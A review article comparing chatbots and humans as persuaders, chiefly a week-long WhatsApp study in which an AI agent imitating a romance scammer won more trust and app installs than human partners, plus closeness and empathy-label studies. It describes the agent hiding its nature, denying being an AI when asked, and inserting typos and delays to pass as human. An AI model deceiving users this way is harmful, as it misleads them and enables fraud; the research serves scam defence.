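# Comparing language models and humans as persuaders over long emotional conversations

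## What does it mean to compare a chatbot and a person as persuaders?

Persuasion research studies how one party changes what another thinks or does. Since about 2023, a growing part of it has compared large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with people attempting the same persuasive tasks. In these experiments, persuaders may argue about government policy, ask for a donation, seek repayment of an overdue loan or try to become someone's friend. The person they try to persuade is called the persuadee.

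In most of the experiments, the person being persuaded chats for about 15 minutes and then fills in a questionnaire. Friendships and romance frauds last for weeks, and most of the talk in them is personal. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports the only published experiment in which people texted both a machine and a human about their lives for days. Because it had only 22 participants, its results should be checked against those of the larger, shorter studies.

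### From language model to texting partner

After its first round of training, on enormous amounts of text, a language model can only continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, keep to a role and refuse some requests. Whoever runs the chatbot adds a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation that the user normally doesn't see. The prompt may ask for a helpful assistant or describe a persona, meaning an invented identity and life story. Gressel and colleagues wrote two personas, a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai and a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi, each with hobbies, a family and past relationships. The model has learned the way warm people write from fiction and supportive exchanges online, and it can keep writing that way over a long conversation, though these experiments are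 not concerned with whether it feels anything.

A persona alone would not make a model convincing for a week on WhatsApp, because a bare model answers instantly in long, faultless paragraphs, never writes first and does not register that a night has passed. So the researchers wrapped the model in software that supplies memory, timing and the ability to start a conversation. The whole package is called an agent. Each morning, their agent assembled a new prompt from the backstory, the day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. A further stage split each reply into short messages, added small typos and delayed the reply, sometimes by minutes. After a long silence, the agent used a separate model call to determine whether the participant had signed off or might welcome a message, and sent a light check-in if a message seemed welcome. It also went offline overnight.

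Other experiments use much simpler systems. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had PaLM 2, an older Google model, invent six students and answer a fixed list of questions as each of them. Participants later read those stored answers, believing that a partner was typing. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender's automated debt collector, which sorts what a borrower says into seven categories and speaks a scripted reply in a synthetic voice. Headlines may call all three systems "AI", but a result for one does not automatically hold for the others.

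### Four outcomes that often get run together

Attitude change is the shift in how much a person says they agree with a position. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured it in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by asking people to rate a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation, and averaging the three ratings.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a partner one cannot monitor. People can report trust on a questionnaire or show it by taking a risk. Gressel and colleagues asked participants, among other things, whether they could count on their partner to keep promises and whether they could confide in that partner. For fraud, the relevant kind is exploitable trust, which is strong enough that the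 person will act on a later request.

Closeness is a feeling of connection to the partner. Kleinert and colleagues measured it by showing participants nine pictures of two circles, one for the participant and one for the partner, with more overlap in each successive picture. Participants picked the picture that best matched how close they felt.

Compliance is doing what the persuader asks, such as installing an app, donating, or repaying a loan. Researchers often also measure intention, which is what people say they will do. Intention is easier to measure, but people don't always follow through.

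The studies do not always separate trust from closeness. Gressel and colleagues averaged a scale of felt connection with their trust scales, so their overall trust score partly measures closeness. Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust, using a game in which a player decides how much real money to give a partner who may keep it. They dropped the measure because 47.4% of participants gave the maximum, which left little room for a difference between conditions to appear. Their published comparison therefore covers only closeness.

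A persuader can change attitudes more than another and still get less compliance, as an invented example shows. A blood service wants more donors, so a hundred people chat about giving blood with a chatbot and another hundred with a retired nurse. The chatbot answers every worry about needles and iron levels, and its group's agreement that healthy adults should give blood rises by 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 5 for the nurse's group. The nurse talks mostly about her years on the ward and ends by asking each person to come in on Thursday. Twenty people from her group turn up, compared with eight from the chatbot's, perhaps because people mind less about letting a chatbot down. A researcher who measured only attitudes would wrongly advise the blood service to use the chatbot.

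Studies have also found that results can differ from one outcome to another. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people, in which chatbots tried to change opinions and to get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The effects on action could be large, including 19.7 percentage points on petition signing, but there was no evidence that they correlated with the effects on attitudes. Supplying information changed opinions, but the researchers found no sign that it drove the actions. Zhou and colleagues pooled 146 studies of people dealing with either a human or an artificial partner of matched ability. Trust did not differ significantly between the two, but people liked the artificial partners less and behaved less generously towards them. Those partners included robots and scripted characters,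 so the averages are a poor guide to current chatbots, but they do show that an artificial partner can do about as well as a human on one outcome and clearly worse on another.

### Blinding

Participants are blinded when nobody tells them whether their partner is a human or a machine. Some experimenters only withhold this information, while others also deceive participants. Hackenburg and colleagues left the question open. Gressel and colleagues told participants that they would be texting two people, although one partner was a model instructed to hide that it was an AI. Their ethics board allowed the deception on several conditions, including a full explanation afterwards.

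Researchers blind participants because of the label effect, the change in people's responses that comes from being told their partner is an AI, whether or not it is. Kleinert and colleagues isolated this effect by varying the label separately from the source, so some participants read human answers believing a machine had produced them. The debt-collection study had no blinding, since borrowers could easily hear that the voice was synthetic. Its results therefore combine how well the machine argued with how people feel about a machine collecting their debt.

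Whether participants should know they are talking to an AI depends on what the study is meant to inform. Blinded results are the relevant ones for impersonation and fraud, because a fraudster won't reveal that they are using an AI. A company whose chatbot has to introduce itself as an AI learns more from a study in which people know.

### Control conversations and percentage points

When people are asked the same question twice, their answers drift even if nobody has tried to persuade them, and a pleasant chat about anything may leave them more agreeable. A control conversation, which has no persuasive aim, measures how much their answers would have changed anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues used a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic as their control.

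Suppose that average agreement with a policy stands at 50 before any conversation. Among people who have the control conversation it ends at 51. Among people who talk to an untrained human persuader it ends at 55.7. The second group rose by 5.7 points, but one of those points would have come without any persuasion, so the persuader's effect is

55.7 − 51 = 4.7 percentage points.

The 50 and the 51 are made up. The 4.7 is the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for 132 ordinary people recruited online, after adjusting for each persuadee's starting attitude and for the issue. In the same experiment, the AI did 8.2 points better than these laypeople, which puts it roughly 12.9 points above the control. The 12.9 is the AI's effect compared with no persuasion, but it is easy to misquote as its lead over humans.

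The meaning of a percentage point also depends on the outcome being measured. If the outcome is whether people comply, a percentage point is one more person in every hundred. In the same team's donation experiment, where each persuadee could give away any part of a £1 bonus, it is an average of one extra penny per person.

Gressel and colleagues had no control conversation. Both partners spent the week trying to win trust, so the study can show which of them did better but not how many participants would have installed an app for a stranger who had only made small talk during that time.

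### Both partners, or only one

Every participant had both a chatbot and a human partner, which is called a within-subjects design. Researchers can then compare each person's two ratings. Someone who trusts everybody will rate both partners high, but that doesn't affect the difference between the ratings, so the study needs fewer participants to detect one. The drawback is that the two partners can interfere with each other. Time spent texting one leaves less for the other, and a merely polite partner may seem cold beside an attentive one.

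A between-subjects design, in which each participant has only one partner, removes that contrast. It relies on random assignment to make the groups alike, which requires many more participants. Kleinert and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 318 for each of their two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues also used this design, with thousands of persuadees.

Whichever design researchers choose, the result depends on which humans they recruit, including their training and motivation. A chatbot found to be "more persuasive than humans" has outperformed only those particular people. The human partners in the week-long study worked at a university and had six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, often, the desperation of forced labour. The closeness study represented humans with stored answers from three men and three women,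 who had been asked to spend no more than 90 seconds on each question. The lender's human callers were professionals whose pay depended partly on what they collected, and the expert contests included champion debaters.

### The scam behind the main experiment

Romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, is a fraud in which scammers build a romantic or friendly bond with a victim over weeks, then steer them into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues divide it into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the first, workers send "wrong number" texts or dating-site messages in bulk, ask about age, job and investment experience, and drop anyone who seems poor or wary. In the second, a worker builds trust by writing every day for weeks or months as an attractive, prosperous persona, mirroring the victim's interests and gradually introducing investments as friendly advice.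 In the third, a senior operator takes over the conversation and brings the victim onto a fraudulent trading platform, where small early winnings, often with real withdrawals, encourage larger deposits that the victim never recovers. The week-long experiment imitates the second stage and ends with a request to install a harmless app. Installing the app is a proxy outcome, a safe substitute for an action that no ethics board would let researchers test.

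### What researchers believed earlier

For some years, the best summary of the evidence was that AI was about as persuasive as people overall. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, reached this result by pooling 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI was weaker at shaping intentions but did not differ significantly from people in its effect on perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour. According to a summary from CityU, the Hong Kong university where Huang works, "AI" included robot journalists, recommendation systems and AI doctors as well as chatbots and smart speakers. The summary also says that AI influenced behaviour more than humans did when communication was one-way, but not when people could reply. The article came out in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT, so most of the systems in it must have been of an older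 kind.

A later meta-analysis restricted to language models also found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But the individual results varied far more than chance would explain, so models may be more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others. The model used, the format of the conversation and the subject together accounted for most of the variation, though this is weak evidence because there were only twelve estimates. Ten of the estimates measured attitudes, one measured an intention and one measured behaviour, and none came from a conversation lasting days.

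Studies of long conversations with AI usually don't include a human persuader for comparison. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults through four weeks of weekday chats. Every participant talked to an AI model, which the researchers had adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking, or to act as if it wanted a personal bond. Among the main studies, only the one by Gressel and colleagues directly compares an AI with humans over long, emotional conversations.

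| Study | Length | Emotional content | Human comparison group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each partner | Yes: friendship and emotional support | Trained university staff | Trust, closeness, compliance (installing an app) |
| Kleinert and colleagues | One exchange of about 15 minutes | Yes in "deep talk", little in small talk | Students' stored answers | Closeness |
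| Hackenburg and colleagues | Single chats, typically 10 to 14 minutes | Little: policy arguments and a charity appeal | Laypeople, elite debaters, professional canvassers | Attitude change, compliance (donating) |
| Choi and colleagues | Short phone calls, repeated while the debt is unpaid | Little: pressure to pay, no personal bond | Professional debt collectors | Compliance (repaying) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Yes for the group given personal topics, little for the group given politics | None | Closeness and attachment |

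## What happened when people texted a chatbot and a human for a week?

By the end of the week, participants trusted the chatbot more than the human and were more likely to install an app at its request. Gressel and colleagues report in their abstract that 46% complied with the chatbot and 18% with the human. The difference in trust holds up fairly well under reanalysis, but the difference in compliance is less certain. Parts of the study's design may also have favoured the chatbot.

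The experiment took place in early 2025, according to the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). The agent wrote its messages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since withdrawn. The team posted its results in December 2025 and published a revised version at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in August 2026.

### The volunteers and the cover story

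Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university, Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham in India, and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, whose data the team had decided in advance to exclude. The other 32 enrolled in the main study, and 22 finished it. Those who finished were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, aged from 18 to over 65, and most had a bachelor's or master's degree. Everyone who completed the seven days and the exit survey could claim $20.

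The researchers told the volunteers that they were studying how people form relationships online. Each volunteer would text two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day per partner, or at least 1 hour 45 minutes with each over the week. They could talk about anything, but only in English and only by text, with no calls, voice notes, pictures or links.

The partners always made first contact and introduced themselves as part of the study team, according to the preprint by Gressel and colleagues. Participants knew that a university had arranged the contact and was recording the chats, which probably made both partners seem safer than a stranger met by chance online. This may have raised trust and compliance, but it gives neither partner an obvious advantage.

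Because the study relied on deception, the team screened volunteers for severe distress beforehand. During the week, software scanned the messages for worrying keywords and a research assistant read the chats twice a day. No participant became distressed.

### Seven days of texting

The human partners, who were staff at the same university, received six hours of training over two days and adjusted their approach after the pilot. The humans and the agent had similar personas and the same general instructions, which the team drew from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. Both were told to offer emotional support, keep in regular contact and stay platonic. Each participant's partners were of the opposite gender, as is typical in real scams. No partner followed a fixed script, and each had a separate version of the agenda.

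The agent's agenda began with icebreakers and talk about culture, then moved to food, hobbies and childhood memories. On the third day it included a gentle question about the participant's mental well-being. The fourth day was a "sick day", meant to draw sympathy, when the persona had a mild fever and a sore throat and wrote at most two sentences per message. On the fifth day the persona had recovered and mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the sixth day the agenda covered the weekend and how the friendship was developing.

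On the seventh day, the agent said the study was nearly over and asked the participant to download and review the productivity app. Supposedly, the male persona, Jairam, had helped optimise the app and the female persona, Ananya, had worked on its design. It was a real, harmless app from the official stores, with few downloads. The human partner made a similar request that day, for a puzzle app and with a different pretext.

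Participants then rated each partner separately in the exit survey. The researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI only after the trust questions, so the reveal cannot have affected the ratings.

### Trust

For each partner, participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from three published questionnaires, one of which supplied two scales, for reliableness and emotional trust.

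| Scale | What the statements covered | Standardised difference in the AI's favour | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the partner would want to listen and would not exploit hurt feelings | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling more positive, connected, emotionally affected and less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises and turn up to a meeting | 0.40 | 0.076 |
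| Virtual trust | Trusting the partner online and sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Average of the above | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if participants in general trusted AI and human partners equally. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The AI's leads on emotional trust, connection and overall trust were significant by that standard, but its leads on reliableness and virtual trust were not and could more easily be due to chance.

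The standardised difference gives the size of the lead. To calculate it, one subtracts each participant's score for the human from the same participant's score for the AI, averages the 22 results, and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Multiplying by the square root of the number of participants then gives the test statistic, t, from which the p-value follows. For overall trust:

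t = 0.637 × √22 ≈ 2.99, which gives p ≈ 0.007.

Gressel and colleagues label these effect sizes r, the usual symbol for a correlation. But the numbers match all five p-values only if they are standardised differences, so anyone who reads them as correlations will misjudge the size of the effect.

Greenberg reports an average trust score of 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human, a gap of 0.47 points on a scale with four points between the lowest and highest scores. Combined with the published effect size, this gap implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the true gap could be very small or fairly large. If the differences between each participant's two scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of participants trusted the AI more than the human.

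Running five tests also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by five, giving 0.01. Emotional trust and overall trust are still significant at that threshold, but connection is not. The two trust results are not independent evidence, because the overall trust measure includes emotional trust.

The wording of the emotional trust scale may also have favored the AI. Two of its three statements are about whether the partner would want to listen, and an agent that answers everything with interest can easily score highly on those. Reliableness is arguably closer to the kind of trust that can be exploited, since a victim has to believe that the other person will do as promised. The AI's lead there was smaller, but with 22 people the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.6 standard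 deviations or more, so this doesn't show that the partners were equally trusted. One of the three virtual trust statements is about whether the participant's opinions on WhatsApp match those in real life, which has little to do with either partner.

The researchers also compared trust in both partners with a "baseline" of general trust and concluded that the human had raised trust modestly and the AI much more. But the baseline came from a separate questionnaire in the exit survey, which covered matters such as caution with strangers and the honesty of salespeople. Because participants weren't asked the same questions at the start and end of the week, we can't tell how much their trust in either partner grew.

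### The app request

The 46% compliance rate reported for the AI doesn't match any whole number of the 22 participants. Ten people would be 45.45%, which rounds to 45%, and eleven would be 50%. Somebody probably rounded 45.45 to 45.5 and then rounded again to 46. If so, ten participants complied with the AI. Four complied with the human, since four out of 22 is 18.2%, which matches the reported figure. That is a difference of six people.

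Gressel and colleagues call the AI's compliance rate "significantly higher" but report no test of it. Because the same people received both requests, the right test uses only those who complied with one partner and not the other. People who installed both apps, or neither, provide no information about which partner was more persuasive. If the two partners were equally persuasive, each person who complied with only one would be as likely to have complied with the human as with the AI.

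Suppose that all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. Then six people complied only with the AI and nobody complied only with the human. The chance that six coin tosses all land the same way, whether heads or tails, is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03.

If nobody complied with both partners, ten people complied only with the AI and four only with the human. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The published percentages fit both situations and everything in between.

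| Complied with both | Only with the AI | Only with the human | With neither | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |

The result is significant only in the top row. If people's two decisions were unrelated, about two people would comply with both partners on average, and there would be only about a 3% chance that all four who complied with the human were among the ten who complied with the AI. The decisions are probably related, since some people are more willing than others to install something for a friendly acquaintance. That makes the upper rows more likely, but it doesn't settle which row is correct.

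The number of people who complied with both the chatbot and the human would settle whether the gap is statistically significant. The USENIX version repeats the percentages without counts. The team's released materials cover its scam-filter tests but not the participants' answers, so outsiders cannot calculate the number. A larger study would also help. If the true gap is as large as the observed one and about two in 22 people comply with both, roughly 50 participants would have to finish for an 80% chance of a significant result.

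It is also unclear what counted as compliance. Gressel and colleagues say they measured how many participants complied with the request to "download and try" an app, but they don't say how they confirmed that anyone had done so. In the preprint, they describe the AI's request as coming through a shortened link, so they may have counted clicks. Greenberg writes that participants "agreed" to download the apps. But a participant might agree out of politeness without opening the link, or open it without installing anything. The link may even have put some people off, since the study's rules had told them not to send or ask for links.

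The researchers present the app request as a test of whether trust can be exploited. But they compare only the two groups' overall installation rates, and don't report whether the people who installed the AI's app were the ones who trusted it most. The higher trust and the higher compliance may have separate causes, as changes in opinion and changes in action seemed to have in the petition experiments.

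### Where the messages went

Participants sent far more messages to the AI than to the human. Gressel and colleagues report that the AI received 70% to 80% of the messages, which they describe as "nearly 2x more" than the human received. Most readers will take that to mean almost twice as many, which would be a share of just under 67%. A 70% share is 2.3 times as many messages, and an 80% share is four times as many. The phrase fits the percentages only if "2x more" means three times as many, a 75% share. Greenberg puts the AI's share at 80%.

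The researchers take the imbalance as a sign of greater engagement and interest, but people also write more to a partner who writes more to them, and the agent's short bursts and check-ins gave participants plenty to answer. The paper doesn't report how many messages each partner sent or how long participants spent with each. Someone could have spent 15 minutes with each partner and still sent most of their messages to the faster one.

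If participants talked several times as much with the AI as with the human, they may also have given it higher trust scores for that reason. A human who wrote as often might have closed some of the gap.

### Did anyone notice?

Some participants wondered during the week whether their partner was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much. Nearly all of them decided it was human. One became suspicious because the answers were so "nice and caring" and asked whether the partner was using AI to write them. The agent replied that it was typing in between work projects, and the participant believed it. The agent also made some obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time, but avoided detection with excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." According to Greenberg, only one participant worked out without help that the partner was a chatbot.

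After answering the trust questions, participants learned that one of their two partners had been an AI and were asked which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Random guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, with about a 1 in 16,500 chance of 20 or more, so the chats must have contained clues.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, arguing that once participants knew an AI was involved, they reinterpreted oddities they had earlier overlooked or explained away. Gressel told Greenberg that scam victims also find the deception obvious once they realise it has happened. This is plausible, but hindsight bias normally means exaggerating how much one knew all along. It could make participants overconfident in their choice without making the choice correct. The simpler explanation is that people noticed real differences between the partners but had no reason to connect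 them with a machine until somebody mentioned one.

So the blinding worked in that participants didn't know what they were talking to, even though the agent could be told apart from a person. Picking the AI out of a pair is easier than judging a single partner, because the human provides a comparison. People texting only the agent, even after a warning, might do worse than 20 out of 22.

The survey also asked participants how surprised they were and how convinced they had been that the AI was human. The researchers publish no figures for either answer, so it is unclear how common serious doubts were. Their evidence of surprise comes from individual comments, such as "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

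### Was the contest fair?

The two app requests differed in ways that could have affected compliance. The agent had mentioned its app two days in advance, and its persona had supposedly worked on the app, so installing and reviewing it was a favour to a friend. The human recommended a puzzle app, which some people would decline because they don't like puzzles. Some of the 27-point gap may therefore come from the apps and the stories around them.

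The researchers told Greenberg that the two requests had to differ because identical ones would have made participants suspicious. But that doesn't explain why the AI always had the productivity app. The team could have given the AI the productivity app for half the participants and the puzzle app for the other half, with the human taking whichever was left. Every participant would still have received two different requests, and any advantage of one app over the other would have cancelled out.

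The human and AI partners may also have differed in how much attention they could give. The humans took part as one of their regular work duties, which Gressel and colleagues say kept them consistently available and free of competing demands. But employees still have meetings, meals and evenings off, while the agent answered within minutes whenever it was online and was not subject to fatigue. The researchers do not say how quickly the humans replied or how many participants each of them was texting at once.

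Participants' comments suggest that attention mattered a lot. One described the AI as a "very good listener" who was interested in everything, and another called its company "almost addictive". Whether the AI's constant availability makes the comparison unfair depends on the question being asked. If the question is whether software could replace a worker in this role, availability is a real advantage and belongs in the result. But a fair test of whether a model writes more trustworthy messages than a person would have to match the partners on reply times and number of messages.

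Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The researchers describe their reasons as unrelated to the study, but elsewhere list them as "time commitment or interest". Losing interest in the conversations is related to how engaging the partners were, which the study was examining. Everyone had both partners, so the withdrawals could not leave one partner with a more favourable group than the other. But the people who stayed may have been unusually fond of the AI, because those who found its constant messages tiresome had a good reason to quit.

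The ten people who dropped out would have erased the average trust gap only if they had preferred the human by about one point each on the five-point scale. The compliance result is more fragile, since the two partners would have tied if six of the ten had installed only the human's app and the other four had installed neither. If all ten had refused both requests, the rates would fall to 31% for the chatbot and 13% for the human, and the p-values in the table would stay the same.

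Finally, the human partners may have been less skilled than real scammers. Greenberg reports that the researchers call the human partner "an expert in romance scams". The paper describes only briefly trained university staff, and the text that participants read at the end calls the human "a member of our research team". All three descriptions could fit someone who had studied scams closely but never run one. Gressel and colleagues call the human result a conservative estimate of what a real syndicate could do, meaning that they would expect practised scammers to do better. Against such scammers, the AI's lead could be smaller or disappear.

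The paper also does not state how many human partners there were. If there were only two or three, one person's dry manner or slow replies could have lowered many participants' scores. The p-values account for chance in which participants took part, but not in which staff members the team chose. The same agent might have lost to different staff members. Gressel and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion than in their abstract, writing that language models "may match humans in building emotional trust".

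## Do people feel closer to a chatbot than to a person, and does knowing it is a machine matter?

The week-long texting study could not separate the effect of what the chatbot wrote from the effect of how often it wrote. Kleinert and colleagues avoided this problem by having all 492 participants read the same number of answers from a partner, whether a human or an AI had written them. When participants thought the partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to real people, although the evidence for this difference is weaker than the published test suggests. Participants who thought the partner was an AI felt less close to their partner, but they still grew closer.

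### Fifteen minutes of questions

The researchers used the Fast Friends Procedure, an exercise that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Two people take turns answering the same questions, and each reads what the other has written. The participants, students in Germany aged 18 to 35, began with three warm-up questions about their name, home and field of study. In the first experiment, which had 322 participants, half then got eight small-talk questions and the other half got eight "deep-talk" questions, about subjects such as their most treasured memory or what they value in a friendship. Everyone believed that their partner was a person of their own gender. The partner's answers were stored in advance and appeared after random waits of 3 to 10 seconds, which made them look live.

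The team had predicted that humans would create more closeness than the AI, especially in deep talk. Instead, deep talk with the AI's characters produced an average closeness of 4.48 on the nine-picture scale, compared with 3.85 for the humans (p = 0.028), a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. Whether a human or an AI had written the answers accounted for 3% of the variation in closeness, with a confidence interval from 0% to about 10%. In small talk the humans scored higher, 4.33 to 3.82, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Across both kinds of talk, the two averages were almost the same.

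### The head start

Part of the AI's lead existed before the main questions began. Participants also rated their closeness just after the warm-up, when everyone had read answers from the same AI-written characters. Kleinert and colleagues report how much closeness grew after that, so subtracting the growth from the final score gives the approximate starting score.

| Questions | Who wrote the answers | Start | Growth | End |
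|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Humans | 3.20 | 1.13 | 4.33 |
| Small talk | AI | 2.83 | 0.99 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | Humans | 2.78 | 1.07 | 3.85 |
| Deep talk | AI | 3.15 | 1.33 | 4.48 |

In deep talk, the AI group started 0.37 points ahead, and its lead grew by only another 0.26. The partners' answers had not yet differed at the start, so they cannot explain the initial lead. That lead must come from chance in who was assigned to which group, but a comparison of final scores counts it as part of the AI's effect. Based on the published t-values, the difference in growth alone has a p-value of about 0.17.

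The team had registered the final score as its main measure in advance, partly because first impressions already affect the starting score. Using the final score makes sense when some participants have been told that they are dealing with an AI, but here every group had the same information. The fairest test would adjust for each person's starting score, and anyone could run it because the data are public. For now, the safest reading is that the AI's answers created about as much closeness as the humans' did, and perhaps a little more when the questions were personal. The team's comparison of growth, which combined small talk and deep talk, also favoured no difference.

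### Did the AI open up more?

Kleinert and colleagues think the AI's characters created closeness through self-disclosure, or revealing personal things about oneself. In the University of Freiburg's press statement *Artificial Intelligence can generate a feeling of intimacy* (2026), Kleinert suggests that people are cautious with strangers at first. The AI's invented students had nothing to hide, but the six humans had particular reason to be cautious, because they wrote their answers in a room full of other volunteers and knew that one of those volunteers would read them afterwards.

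To test the idea, the team used software to score each text by its share of words that refer to oneself (such as "I" and "my"), to emotions or to social life. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the humans' 32.3, though they were about equally long. Participants felt closer to partners with higher scores (a correlation of 0.24), and they disclosed slightly more themselves when the partner was an AI (34.8 compared with 33.3, p = 0.049).

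A word count is a crude measure of disclosure. In "My friends and family make me happy", five of the seven words count, while "The tumour came back in March" scores zero. The correlation is also weak evidence of a cause. There were only twelve sets of deep-talk answers, and the AI's generally scored higher than the humans', so any other difference between them, such as fluency or cheerfulness, could have produced a similar correlation. A proper test would vary how much the partner reveals while keeping the author the same. The last step of the explanation is also poorly supported. The paper's discussion links participants' own disclosure to closeness, but the results section reports no significant association (p = 0.14).

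Because the answers were stored in advance, no partner could ask a follow-up question, remember an earlier remark or respond to something painful. The experiment compared what an early-2024 model and six people wrote about themselves, so it cannot show which would be the better listener. Nobody had asked the model or the people to win anyone over, and Kleinert and colleagues acknowledge that people trying to build a relationship might do better. A newer model might also do better than PaLM 2.

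### What the AI label changed

The second experiment covered only deep talk. It reused the 164 deep-talk participants from the first and added 170 who were told that their partner was an AI, although about half of the new participants read answers written by humans. Average closeness was 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label (p = 0.028), a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both groups read the same answers, so the gap cannot come from differences in the writing.

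Closeness still grew by 1.03 points among people who believed their partner was an AI, compared with 1.21 among those who believed it was human. That 0.18-point difference accounts for less than half of the final gap, and the rest was already there after the warm-up. This time the early gap may not be due to chance, because participants had learned before they began whether their partner was supposedly an AI or a human. The AI label seems to have reduced initial closeness more than it slowed its growth.

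People also wrote less to a supposed AI, averaging 182 words compared with 198, which the researchers take as a sign of lower motivation. Those who wrote more felt closer, but feeling closer could have led them to write more.

Kleinert and colleagues state in their title that AI outperforms humans "but only when labelled as human". The published averages suggest that the AI's lead disappeared under the AI label, with both kinds of answer scoring about 3.7. But the test of whether the label hurt the AI's answers more than the humans' was not significant (p = 0.155). The experiment is therefore better evidence that the AI label lowers scores in general than that the AI's lead depends on being labelled as human.

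### Empathy with and without the label

Researchers have more often tested how labels affect perceived empathy, usually by asking people how understanding or caring a message seems. AI messages tend to rate well when people don't know the source. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite a meta-analysis in which AI scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than humans for short empathic replies. They caution that most participants in this research did not know who had written the replies and could not choose the source.

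In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) describe an early experiment on feeling heard. People generally rated AI replies as more supportive than human ones, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies came out equal.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on how labelling a message as human or AI changes people's response to it. According to a summary from Hebrew University (2025), over 6,000 participants in nine studies rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. This difference came mainly from messages that stressed shared feeling and care. Participants also found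 a reply less empathic if they merely suspected that a human had used AI to help write it.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a smaller penalty for the AI label. Their participants read relationship advice written by humans or GPT-4, with labels that were sometimes false. In both experiments, people rated the AI's advice higher overall, whatever the label. The first experiment found no significant label effect, but nearly a third of participants could not correctly recall who they had been told wrote the advice. The second experiment repeated the label on every page. There, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, and ratings of emotional empathy (how far the author seemed to share the other person's feelings) from 3.41 to 3.08. The effects on understanding and on motivation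 to help did not pass the researchers' threshold. The label may have mattered less than it did in Rubin and colleagues' research because these participants were judging advice meant for somebody else.

Both teams found a penalty when a message claims to share a feeling. Users make a similar distinction in interviews. Almost everyone interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, though they could still value what it wrote. Most said it differed from human empathy in "resonating and caring".

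People can also prefer human empathy even when they rate AI empathy higher. In four studies by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants chose between a human and an AI reply, always knowing which was which. They picked the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies as more empathic and as having taken more effort. The AI's lead was large over replies by student assistants but small over a selection of high-quality human replies. The AI had no consistent lead in how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed, the ratings nearest to closeness, so a reply that seems more empathic does not necessarily make people feel closer to its author.

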